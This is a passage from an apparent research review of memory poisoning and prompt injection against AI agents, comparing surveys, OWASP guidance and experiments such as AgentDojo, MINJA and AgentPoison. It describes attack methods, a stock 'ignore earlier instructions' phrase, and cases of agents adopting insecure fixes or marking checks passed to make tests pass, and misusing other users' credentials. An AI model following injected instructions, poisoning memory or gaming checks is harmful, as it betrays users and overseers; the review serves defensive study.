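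SAVER records what happened to a piece of information but does not set a standard for systems to meet. It also raises a problem for Lin and colleagues' provenance requirement. Chen, Feng and colleagues warn that summaries and the model's internal representations partly erase the record of where information came from. An agent that heavily compresses its history may therefore be unable to supply a complete lineage, even if its developers carefully log each write.

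| Survey | What it divides | Main omission for this subject |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | The life of a memory entry | Attacks that begin and end in one session |
| Chu | Layers of the agent, and the delay before harm | Deletion and recovery |
| Lahjouji and Colaco | Places where the agent meets sensitive data | Harm without disclosure |
| Chen, Feng and colleagues | Changes in stored information and its authority | Tool attacks that leave nothing behind |

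Chu's survey and the one by Lin and colleagues each include a table in which only that survey meets every criterion. The writers chose their own criteria, so the tables are better evidence of what each survey set out to do than of which is best. For someone designing a memory system, Lin and colleagues' phases are the most practical guide because they include removal. SAVER is more useful for investigating an incident in which a remark became a rule.

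### Industry and official lists

OWASP (2025) published the best-known industry list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. Its entry ASI06 is "Memory & Context Poisoning". According to the summary in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, attackers poison document stores, memory or context windows to plant false knowledge, bias the agent's reasoning or trigger risky behaviour across sessions or agents. Another entry, ASI01, covers agent goal hijack, in which the attacker manipulates the agent's natural-language input to change its goals.

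A co-lead of ASI06, writing for OWASP, says the risk extends to local configuration and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points in the agent's work) as well as memory files. An attacker who changes a hook can influence every later session without adding anything to what most surveys would call memory. The co-lead recommends scrutinizing retained context as closely as login credentials and code execution paths.

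PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a security vendor's guide to the entry, gives more specific controls. It recommends checking content before each write, separating memory by user and customer, scoring entries by provenance, letting unverified entries expire, and having a person review high-risk recalls. These correspond closely to Lin and colleagues' first three requirements. The guide omits rollback, and expiry is a weak substitute for verified forgetting because it removes an entry without showing that no copies remain. PointGuard AI sells products that inspect memory writes and separate memories, so it has a commercial interest in recommending both. The guide also places leaks between customers' data under ASI06, although such leaks can happen without any poisoning.

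OWASP says the list took more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers, and was "informed by real incidents". The list therefore rests on expert judgement and collected cases, which are a reasonable basis for deciding what developers should check, particularly when attacks are new and victims may not notice them. This evidence cannot show how common memory poisoning is, or how much any recommended control reduces it.

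OWASP has a separate list for language-model applications, with a new edition in summer 2026. Before that edition, Chu compared OWASP's categories with five documented attacks. Three fell under "prompt injection" although they need different defences: a poisoned document collection, a jailbreak that spreads between agents, and a string of characters optimised to defeat a model's safety training. Such a broad category helps a team remember a risk but does not show where to put the control.

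Chu sees a similar limitation in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It describes what attackers do but not where a defender could stop them, and it does not classify attacks by how long they take to cause harm. MITRE keeps adding to the catalogue, so this assessment may soon be out of date.

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises an institution's work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Chen, Feng and colleagues group it with Microsoft's AI Risk Assessment as guidance on who is responsible for risks, how to test for them and how to handle incidents. A company can follow such guidance by assigning someone to memory security, but the guidance may not specify what that person should measure. According to Chu, NIST completed its framework before agents with persistent memory were in wide use,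 and based it on the assumption that risks appear as identifiable, separate events. A poisoned memory fits that assumption badly because the write looks routine and the harm comes later.

Chu finds a similar gap in European law. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use or performance, which could in principle include memory poisoning. But neither the Act nor its accompanying technical standards address attacks that arrive through tool outputs or persist in memory, and most agents fall outside the high-risk category.

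### Where prompt injection ends and memory poisoning begins

Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page during a long task. Compaction replaces the page with a summary that keeps one sentence from it, and the agent acts on that sentence an hour later in the same session. Chu would classify this by its delay, as an attack that persists within a session. Lahjouji and Colaco would classify it as prompt injection, because the agent wrote nothing to its memory. Lin and colleagues would mostly leave it out, because they focus on content that outlives a session or passes to another principal. ASI06 appears to include it, since Palo Alto Networks' summary of it mentions context windows. SAVER checks whether the sentence gained authority when it moved from the page to the summary, which doesn't require labeling the attack.

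The surveys and risk lists also differ on whether to include poisoned document collections. ASI06 includes document stores, and Lin and colleagues discuss AgentPoison, an attack in which the attacker can write directly to the store. Lahjouji and Colaco define memory poisoning as planting content through normal interaction, without write access, which would exclude that attacker. Chen, Feng and colleagues treat systems that only search a fixed collection as a related but separate subject, because the agent never updates the collection from its own experience.

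Chen, Feng and colleagues warn that studies labelled "memory poisoning" measure different kinds of success: how often an agent retrieves a bad entry from a store that is already poisoned, how often it saves one in the first place, or how often the attack changes its choice of tool.

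## Experiments with poisoned tool outputs in a single task

The simplest experiments on poisoned tool outputs take place within one task, so the attacker does not need the agent to save anything. The researcher gives the agent tools and a legitimate request, such as checking a dentist's reviews. One tool then returns content in which the researcher has planted an attacker's instruction, such as a review that tells the agent to book an appointment. The researcher records whether the agent followed the attacker's instruction and, in many experiments, whether it also did what the user asked. The second measure is needed because an agent that does nothing would resist every attack.

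### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for later experiments. One of them, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 test cases. Every request requires a tool that returns text outsiders can edit. Thirty of the instructions tell the agent to do direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door. The other 32 tell it to fetch private data and email it to the attacker. Each test starts as if the agent had already called the right tool and received the poisoned result, and scores only what the agent does next. A data theft attack counts as successful only if the agent both fetches the data and sends it.

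The models in these first results are long out of date. GPT-4 carried out 24 per cent of the attacks, or 47 per cent when the researchers added a stock sentence telling it to ignore earlier instructions. A GPT-4 version trained for tool calling carried out about 7 per cent with or without the added sentence. The sentence lowered Claude 2's rate from 11 to 3 per cent, possibly because such blunt wording made the attack easier to recognise. In the data theft attacks, GPT-4 fetched the private data in about a third of the valid cases and then sent it to the attacker 98 per cent of the time, so the thefts that failed almost always failed at the first step.

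*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests the agent as it works through the whole task. It uses four simulated environments (an office workspace, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank) containing emails, files, bookings and accounts that the agent's tools can read and change. It pairs 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals within each environment, for a total of 629 security tests across the four. The attacker's text appears where a third party could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email.

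AgentDojo reports three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security tests in which it completes the user's task without any side effects from the attack.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security tests in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

Ordinary code calculates these by inspecting the environment afterwards, for example to check whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

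In 2024, models completed fewer than 66 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks without an attack. The best version of a generic attack achieved its goal against GPT-4o in 48 per cent of tests, but only about 23 per cent if it addressed the model or the user by the wrong name. The success rate was 92 per cent in the Slack environment, where attackers controlled much of what the tools returned, and zero for a travel goal that required two unrelated harmful actions. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they tried.

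In any test of this kind, an attack may fail only because the agent was unable to carry out the attacker's goal. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo checks for this by also giving the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary user request. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals.

### Recent models against fixed attacks

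Many current models resist AgentDojo's standard attack almost completely. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's Beam model with ten others on AgentDojo's tasks. Reflection AI ran each model 949 times in its own agent software, with a single attack message written to look as if it came from the user. The attack succeeded in 3.1 per cent of runs against Beam, 0.1 per cent against GLM-5.3, and none against Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The most vulnerable model, Inkling 1T, carried out the attacker's goal in 43 per cent of runs, and its success rate on the user's tasks fell from 84 to 51 per cent. Reflection AI cautions that Nemotron 3 Ultra's rate is low, at 1.2 per cent, partly because the model seldom completes any task.

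Results from another fixed test, the October benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), are less reassuring. On average across several families of models, a language model acting as judge classed 19.6 per cent of the attacked runs as compromised, while fixed checks classed 15.4 per cent of the same runs that way. The gap shows how much a published rate can depend on the scoring method. No model openly refused more than 1 per cent of the time, so a refusal would rarely warn the user.

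*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) studies attacks that tamper with the user's own task instead of adding a separate one. These are harder to recognise because the action the attacker wants resembles what the user asked for. Without defences, the attacks succeeded in 11 per cent of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23 per cent against DeepSeek V3.1, the lowest and highest rates among five somewhat older models. DeepSeek V3.1 completed 94 per cent of the user's tasks without an attack and 80 per cent with one.

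### A public competition

To find out what attacks people can devise when they are not limited to a fixed message, researchers run red-teaming competitions, in which participants try to break a system with its owner's consent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one run by the security company Gray Swan. The paper's co-authors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final reply that did not reveal it.

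The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include every trial run, so they partly reflect how many poor ideas participants tried. However, at least one attack worked against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For each model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

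Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Someone attacking by email would seldom know as much. But a more skilled attacker with the same information might do better, so "upper bound" is too strong.

The models in the competition are also about a generation old. More capable models were no longer clearly easier to attack, as the correlation between capability and attack success was weakly negative and not statistically significant. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1 per cent of the competition's attacks work on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because most of the attacks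 in the competition's replay set were collected against less robust models. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models, while none of those collected against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

### Attackers that adapt

Adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts with knowledge of the defence, have weakened many published defences. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested how well current models withstand them in November 2026. A team of AI agents acted as the attacker in 100 synthetic scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker tries to make the target model call a particular tool unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the model record vital signs in a health tracker. The attacker sees how the model responds to each attempt and can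 make up to 320 attempts per scenario.

The table shows the share of scenarios in which the strongest attacker, running on Gemini 4 Argon, eventually succeeded, alongside the rates from Reflection AI's fixed attack.

| Target model | Reflection AI: one fixed attack, share of runs | Kurakin and colleagues: broken within 150 attempts | Kurakin and colleagues: broken within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
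| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 99% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 99% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Not tested | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not tested | 13% | 34% |

Three models almost never followed the fixed message but followed the adaptive attacker's instructions in nearly every scenario. The number of attempts explains only part of this difference, because the attackers' goals also differ between the two tests. In AgentDojo, the attacker's goal is harmful, such as obtaining a security code, and a model may refuse because it recognises the harm. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to isolate whether a model follows instructions in tool outputs. They argue that someone could combine several harmless actions into a harmful one. That is a fair reason to measure the weakness, but a model that follows an injected request to log a pulse rate may still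 refuse to send money to a stranger.

A smaller test suggests that this difference matters. Kurakin and colleagues ran a version of their attacker, with GLM-5.3 as the attacking model, against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and it succeeded in six. With the same two models on the harmless goals, it succeeded in about 89 per cent of scenarios. However, the AgentDojo attacker had 25 attempts instead of 150 and faced Google's defences outside the model, which the main experiments had switched off. It is unclear from the data how much each change contributed to the lower success rate.

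The results also depend on how capable the attacker is. When the attacker ran on one of three weaker Gemini models, no attack on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 150 attempts. When the attacker was as capable as Argon, attacks succeeded in 13 per cent of scenarios. A developer who tests a model against today's typical attacker may therefore overestimate how well it will resist next year's.

Gray Swan tested Reflection AI's model Beam with an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. The tests included prompt injections in 85 realistic agent sessions. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but the attacker could still find a working attack in most scenarios by trying repeatedly.

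### How a low rate becomes a high one

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent of one another, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from a Gray Swan benchmark that can be compared with this formula. A single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases. The formula therefore gives a success rate of about 38 per cent for ten attempts (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and about 99 per cent for a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent.

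The formula overshoots because it treats attempts as independent, with the same chance of success whatever the scenario and however many have already failed. Attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios, so later attempts go into scenarios where the model resists nearly everything. Learning has the opposite effect. When Kurakin and colleagues let their strongest attacker carry lessons over from one scenario to the next, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash held out for 150 attempts fell from 35 to 5 per cent. The formula shows that 4.7 per cent is not a small number, but only a measured curve can show how quickly the risk grows.

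Some developers now publish such curves. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time, or 57.1 per cent with additional safeguards. The coding result is therefore a poor guide to how well the model resists attacks when it browses on screen. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, and that its scores on coding and computer-use safety tests fell between those of two earlier models.

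Whether a real attacker gets 200 attempts depends on how the attack is delivered. Sending 200 emails costs almost nothing, but someone may notice them, and the sender often learns nothing from the failures. An attacker who can run the same model privately avoids both problems by testing attacks there and sending only those that worked. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, which its developer has released for download, although the attacker's test setup may still have different tools and instructions from the victim's.

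### When the tool itself is dishonest

InjecAgent, AgentDojo, the competition and Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios all assume a trustworthy tool that returns text written by someone else. That assumption is less safe when a developer connects an agent to tools run by strangers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes this easy. The operator of an MCP server supplies each tool's name, description and input format.

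A poisoned tool description is harder to resist than a poisoned output for two reasons. First, the model reads the description even if it never calls the tool, so a malicious weather tool could influence how the agent handles a bank transfer. Second, the model is supposed to follow descriptions to some extent, because they explain how to use the tool. Reflection AI's agent software tells the model to treat tool outputs and retrieved content as data and to ignore any instructions in them. A developer could not simply extend that rule to descriptions, since a model that ignored them would not know how to call its tools. AgentDojo places the documentation for every available tool in the agent's prompt, but its attackers cannot alter it, so a low attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence that an agent would resist malicious descriptions.

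A malicious tool can also do harm by returning a false answer that contains no instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that even isolating the part of the agent that plans its actions would not help if the attacker only wants to change a result, such as which hotel a search recommends. The agent would still follow its plan correctly, but it would book the wrong hotel.

Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark, which Reflection AI used on Beam, comes close to testing this. It gives an agent tasks that it can complete honestly or by crossing a stated line. Gray Swan planted an instruction to leak data in documentation that Beam fetched. Beam never followed the instruction, though there were only five such runs. In 6 of 44 other runs, it adopted an insecure fix from an internal forum because the fix made the software pass its tests. The forum post worked as bad advice and did not have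 to override the user's request. But the result does not measure deception alone, because the benchmark also offers the model a tempting shortcut, and Beam might have knowingly accepted the risk.

### What happens after the task

Most of these tests stop soon after the agent reads the poisoned text. Kurakin and colleagues score only the model's next turn, and the competition allowed the agent one turn, in which it could call several tools. AgentDojo runs a single task to the end, but Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that it did not cover a user who gives the agent several tasks without clearing its context. In that case, an injection could stay in the context and take effect during a later task that gives the agent the tools the attack requires.

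With long-term memory, the harm from a poisoned tool output can come in a later session. Suppose an agent reads a poisoned email, refuses its request to forward a file, finishes the user's task correctly, and saves a note that the sender is the new contact for invoices. A test that checks only for the forwarded file would record a failed attack and a completed task. Dash and colleagues count an attack on memory as successful as soon as the attacker's content is in the store, but the harm may come only when the user next asks the agent to pay an invoice. To detect it, a test has to inspect what the agent saved and then run a second session without the email.

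## Experiments where the attacker can write to the memory or query the agent

To test how an agent responds to a poisoned memory, a researcher can write a malicious entry into it directly. A stricter experiment gives the attacker only a user's access, so the attacker has to get the agent to write the entry. In both cases, the researcher then sends requests as an unsuspecting user and counts how often the agent retrieves the entry and acts on it. An attacker who can send requests may also try to find out what the memory holds about other people.

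### A handful of entries in a large store

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, wrote poisoned entries directly to the stores of three agents. They added 20 entries to a driving agent's 23,000 records of past driving, 4 to a question-answering agent's 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and 2 to a health-records agent's 700 records of past queries. They then sent requests containing the trigger phrase that the attack depends on. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, both long out of date.

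The paper's abstract reports an average success rate above 80 per cent with less than 0.1 per cent of the store poisoned. The health-records agent exceeded that limit, with two poisoned entries in 700, or nearly 0.3 per cent. The 80 per cent figure matches the retrieval rate, since every entry the agent retrieved was poisoned in 81.2 per cent of tests. When that happened, the agent took the attacker's intended action 59.4 per cent of the time. The average end-to-end success rate was 62.6 per cent.

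That last figure is oddly high, because multiplying the other two gives only about 48 per cent. Requests that retrieved a mixture of poisoned and legitimate entries may explain part of the gap, and the agent's ordinary mistakes probably explain some of the rest. One version of the question-answering agent answered only about half its questions correctly with no attack. A weaker attack that Chen, Xiang and colleagues ran on that version for comparison almost never got its entries retrieved and never produced the target action, yet it scored 45.1 per cent end to end.

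The retrieval result is more reliable, and it follows from how similarity search works. The model reads only the few entries closest to the request, so an entry's influence depends on its rank. If a system retrieves three entries from a store of 10,000, an attacker can control everything the model reads from the store with three top-ranked entries, or 0.03 per cent of the total. Adding another 10,000 entries on other subjects would not help, because a legitimate entry can displace a poisoned one only by being closer to the request. The trigger makes this unlikely by moving the request into a region of the embedding space with few legitimate entries. Even with a single poisoned entry in the store, retrieval succeeded 62 per cent of the time.

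### Requests from an ordinary user

MINJA, the attack on shared memory by Dong and colleagues, needs no trigger. It aims to make the agent confuse two things, such as two patients, drugs or products. Dong and colleagues tried nine such pairs for each combination of agent, model and dataset. For the health and shopping agents, the attacker sent 15 requests about the targeted patient, drug or product, shuffled among 50 ordinary requests from other users. The researchers then sent 30 new requests that mentioned the same item but contained nothing from the attacker. The question-answering tests were smaller.

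In the paper, an injection counts as successful if the agent generates the intended false reasoning in response to the attacker's request, and an attack counts as successful if that reasoning reappears in the answer to someone else's request.

| Agent | Model | Data | Successful injections | Later requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | GPT-4 | MIMIC-III hospital records | 95.6% | 57.0% |
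| EHRAgent | GPT-4 | eICU intensive-care records | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP | GPT-4 | Webshop, a simulated online shop | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP | GPT-4o | Webshop | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question-answering agent | GPT-4 | MMLU exam questions | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question-answering agent | GPT-4o | MMLU exam questions | 100% | 68.9% |

Injection averaged 98.2 per cent and later effect 76.8 per cent. Injection is easier because the request still contains the attacker's own wording, whereas the later request comes from someone who knows nothing of the attack. The later effect also varied much more from pair to pair, from 30 to 100 per cent for the question-answering agent on GPT-4o. Dong and colleagues measured the later effect after the whole batch of attack requests, so it does not give the chance that a single planted record does harm.

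The attack lowered the health and shopping agents' average accuracy on other tasks by less than two points. The question-answering agent's accuracy on unrelated questions fell by ten points, which is large enough that someone might notice.

The 50 ordinary requests were unrelated to the item under attack, so the poisoned records had little direct competition. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the later effect fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6 to 88.9 per cent on eICU and from 98.9 to 97.8 per cent in the shop. They attribute the larger drop on MIMIC-III to its short queries, which are much alike from one patient to the next and so make the malicious records harder to retrieve. When they attacked a memory that an earlier attack had already poisoned, the second attack's later effect fell from 50 to 30 per cent on one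 MIMIC-III pair and from 86.7 to 70 per cent on one eICU pair.

### When legitimate records are already there

A hospital's agent would normally have genuine records about a patient before an attack. In January 2026, Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested this case in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They used one pair of patients and one question, about the length of a patient's last stay in intensive care, and repeated the attack with 50 wordings. In most tests, the memory already held six genuine records, two of them about the patient under attack. The table shows the percentage of attacks that made the agent answer with the wrong patient's data.

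| Existing records | Attack requests | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues summarise MINJA's original results as over 95 per cent for injection and about 70 per cent for later effect. Their own result for later effect was fairly close to this when the memory was empty. Adding six legitimate records nearly eliminated the effect. Doubling the attack requests did not restore it, but retrieving more records did, at least partly. In the last row, the six existing records and the four attack requests add up to ten, so the agent was probably reading its entire memory. If so, the drop from 62 to 38 per cent on GPT-4o-mini would come from the model following good examples over bad ones when it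 has both, and the further drop to 6 per cent would come from retrieval leaving out the bad ones.

Their injection rates are harder to compare with MINJA's. With the six records present, the rate was 27 per cent on GPT-4o-mini and almost 100 per cent on Llama. The paper explains the first figure in terms of whether a later request retrieves the malicious record, and the second in terms of whether the memory accepts it. MINJA's 95 per cent measures only whether the agent produced the false reasoning when the attacker asked. The experiment therefore shows that planted records had less effect, but not that they became harder to plant.

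The experiment by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues is also small, and it differs from MINJA in a way that favours the defender. It ranks records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. An attack request carries extra text, so by this measure it is further from a plain question about the patient. In the MINJA experiments, Dong and colleagues ranked records by embeddings and found similar results with six embedding models. Their attacker also sent 15 requests, compared with two or four in the experiment by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues.

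I would still expect the main finding to hold in direction, because Dong and colleagues' own MIMIC-III figures move the same way.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues go further and argue that a real health system, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack this way. That does not follow, because records about other subjects offer little protection. A newly admitted patient with no history in the agent's memory may be nearly as exposed as the patient in the empty-memory test.

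### Rates with different denominators

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to a single request. The attacker cannot see or edit the memory but has full access to the language model's internals, which in practice means an open-weight model. The attacker tries to make the agent give a fixed answer whenever someone later asks about a chosen topic, such as health. Tian and colleagues filled two memory systems, MemoryOS and MemGPT, with synthetic conversations from 19 subject areas, planted one poisoned record per topic, and sent about 50 test requests on each topic.

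On MemoryOS, the agent gave the attacker's answer in 76.6 per cent of the cases where it had retrieved the poisoned record. But it retrieved the record for only 46.5 per cent of requests, so the end-to-end rate was

0.465 × 0.766 ≈ 0.356, or 35.6 per cent.

On MemGPT, the same calculation reduces 48.6 per cent to 18.1 per cent. The paper's introduction calls 76.6 per cent the attack success rate, but quoting that figure without the retrieval rate overstates the attack's measured effect more than twofold.

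The 46.5 per cent equals the average of three retrieval rates, which decline over time: 61.4 per cent for the first request on the topic, 42.6 per cent over the first ten, and 35.4 per cent over the first fifty. If the model kept following the record as often as before, the end-to-end rate over fifty requests would be about 27 per cent.

The attack's success also depends heavily on the model. A version developed on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed completely on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions. Developing it on two sizes together raised its success rate after retrieval to 37 per cent on the 3-billion version and 64 per cent on the 14-billion version, but an attack developed on Qwen and Mistral models still failed on Llama. Tian and colleagues designed the attack for memory systems that keep the original text, and a system that rewrites conversations before saving them might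 disable it.

### False records of past successes

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false records in the experience memory of DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent that ran on GPT-4o. The attacker supplies a documentation file containing code that builds a memory store of 110 records when the agent runs it. A hundred of the records describe sound practice, and the other ten present unsafe shortcuts, such as marking a check as passed without running it, as proven methods.

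Srivastava and He then sent 12 ordinary data-analysis requests. Of the 48 records the agent retrieved, 23 (47.9 per cent) were unsafe, although unsafe records made up only 9 per cent of the store. The agent combined the results of a keyword search and an embedding search, so an unsafe record needed to rank highly in only one of the two.

Srivastava and He write that the agent goes on to adopt the unsafe shortcuts, but their results cover only what it retrieved. The attacker also supplied all 110 records, so the test provides little evidence about attacks on a memory that already holds records of the agent's own work. And if an agent runs code from a stranger's file, that code could do harm immediately, which is a more urgent problem than the false examples in its memory. Those examples extend the attack, though, because they remain after the agent has finished with the file.

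Most of these experiments used models that are small or now old. *Is it my preference?* (2026) tests an attack on memory through social interaction on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.8 Max. With a memory system called Hindsight, the attack manipulated the agent's choice of tool in 68 to 84 per cent of cases and leaked private information in 50 to 74 per cent. Two of the three attacks tested for comparison leaked nothing from either GPT-5.6 model. The results show that using a newer model isn't enough to make memory safe, but they don't show that MINJA would work on these models, because the attacker's access is different.

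### Reading what the memory holds

An extraction attack tries to make the agent repeat its stored records. *ADAM*, from April 2026, adapts its requests using an estimate of the stored data's distribution and a measure of uncertainty called entropy. Wizwand's *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on EhrAgent (test)* (2026), a page that collects benchmark results, gives ADAM scores of 76 to 82 on the health-records agent EhrAgent, depending on the language model, compared with 45 to 55 for an earlier attack. On another agent, ReAct, the scores are 70 to 81 compared with 36 to 40. The site labels these scores only "EQ" or "Equality", so they can't be assumed to be the share of records extracted, but they suggest that adapting the requests helps considerably.

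A membership inference attack tests whether a particular statement is stored in an agent's memory. An attacker can use it to confirm something they already suspect about a person. In *MRMMIA*, Chen, Pang and Wang (2026) do this by asking the agent several questions about different details of the statement and scoring how well the answers match it. They tested the attack on agents with two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, using three sets of conversations. When the attacker could see only the agent's replies, a stored statement scored higher than an unstored one 97 to nearly 100 per cent of the time. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of unstored statements were wrongly flagged as stored, the attack detected 45 to 91 per cent of the stored ones, while simply asking about the statement detected none.

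How much an attacker learns from such a result depends on how likely the guess was to be right before the test. If a statement has an even chance of being in the memory, a positive result at that threshold raises that chance to about 98 or 99 per cent. If the attacker tests a thousand guesses and only one is in the memory, a positive result is right only about 4 to 8 per cent of the time, because false alarms far outnumber the one real match.

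The attack has two demanding requirements. In the main tests, the attacker must have the exact statement, and the attacker must always be able to question an agent that uses the victim's memory. Chen, Pang and Wang assume that each user has a separate memory and that the attacker cannot read other users' memories. An outsider would therefore need access to the victim's account or to an agent that answers other people on the victim's behalf.

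An attacker may be able to detect a memory just by reading the agent's ordinary output. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tests whether someone can tell from routine generated text that a particular memory, such as one about a pregnancy, was in the model's context window. In one example, the attack could infer the memory's presence better than chance even though the text never discussed it.

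Agents sometimes disclose details from memory without any attack. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) had Gemini send emails to third parties and checked them for remembered details that the user had not given in that conversation. Gemini disclosed 59 details, 71 per cent of those tested, at least once, including a home address and health information. The overall leakage rate, which is closer to a measure of how often a detail leaks, was 31.9 per cent.

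### Disclosure between users, and what stops it

Giving each user a separate memory prevents one user's request from retrieving another's records, as long as the system enforces the separation on every route to the data. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that the MemClaw flaw described earlier arose because one route didn't check the requesting agent's group or trust level, although the service correctly identified the agent and had rules about which groups' entries it could read. After the developers fixed this on 31 May 2026, a low-trust agent failed in all 36 attempts to read another group's entries.

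Even when users have separate memories, their information can leak through other components. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that affect people besides their user, finds that shared caches, fine-tuned models and retrieval systems can make one user's information available to another. It also finds that deletion and access controls did not always work consistently for different users. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack in which a hostile tool induces an agent to retrieve its own user's private records and pass them to the tool. Separating users does not prevent this attack, because the agent is authorized to read the records, so the control has to limit what the agent sends to tools.

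When users must share a memory, labelling entries by owner makes an agent less likely to misuse them, but it does not replace access control, because the agent can still read every entry. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies agents whose shared memory contains several people's login credentials. The agents misused someone else's credential mainly when the memory held none for the current user and offered only one, worded as if it belonged to that user. Misuse nearly disappeared when the user's own credential was also in the memory. In 29 runs, the agent used another person's credential and still passed the task's official check, so a test of task completion alone would miss the misuse.

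### Where users share enough memory

Dong and colleagues say that the shared memory MINJA depends on is common in agent frameworks, and cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example. It is a poor example, because the setting concerns using people's data for training and does not put one user's saved memories in another's context window.

The health-records agent is a better fit. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues assume that doctors and nurses share its memory because they benefit from each other's past queries. The same reasoning could apply to a company's data-analysis or customer-support agent. Claude Tag and MemClaw also have shared memory, but they save notes and facts, whereas the agents in MINJA's experiments imitate the reasoning in past exchanges. A new test would be needed to show whether MINJA's success rates apply to those products.

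## Experiments where outside content becomes memory

An attacker with no access to an agent's memory or its user's account can still plant text in a document or an email that the agent will read. Three papers from 2026 test this attack, and they measure whether the agent saves the text separately from whether the text affects a later session. Pulipaka and colleagues gave assistants poisoned documents, Dash and colleagues compared two agents running on the same model, and Torres and colleagues sent poisoned emails and calendar invitations to five kinds of memory system. Some saving rates are close to 100 per cent, but the end-to-end success rates vary far more, from almost zero to about three quarters.

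### Getting the false memory saved

Pulipaka and colleagues built 700 pairs, each with an ordinary document and a false memory an attacker might want to plant. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, source code and company filings. In 500 pairs the attacker had a behavioural goal, which was to plant a false preference (such as for one brand of drink), belief or personal detail that would influence the assistant's later answers. The other 200 had agent-action goals, which would change what an agent does with its tools, for example by making it upload exported files to an outside address. In each test the user attached the document and asked an ordinary question about it.

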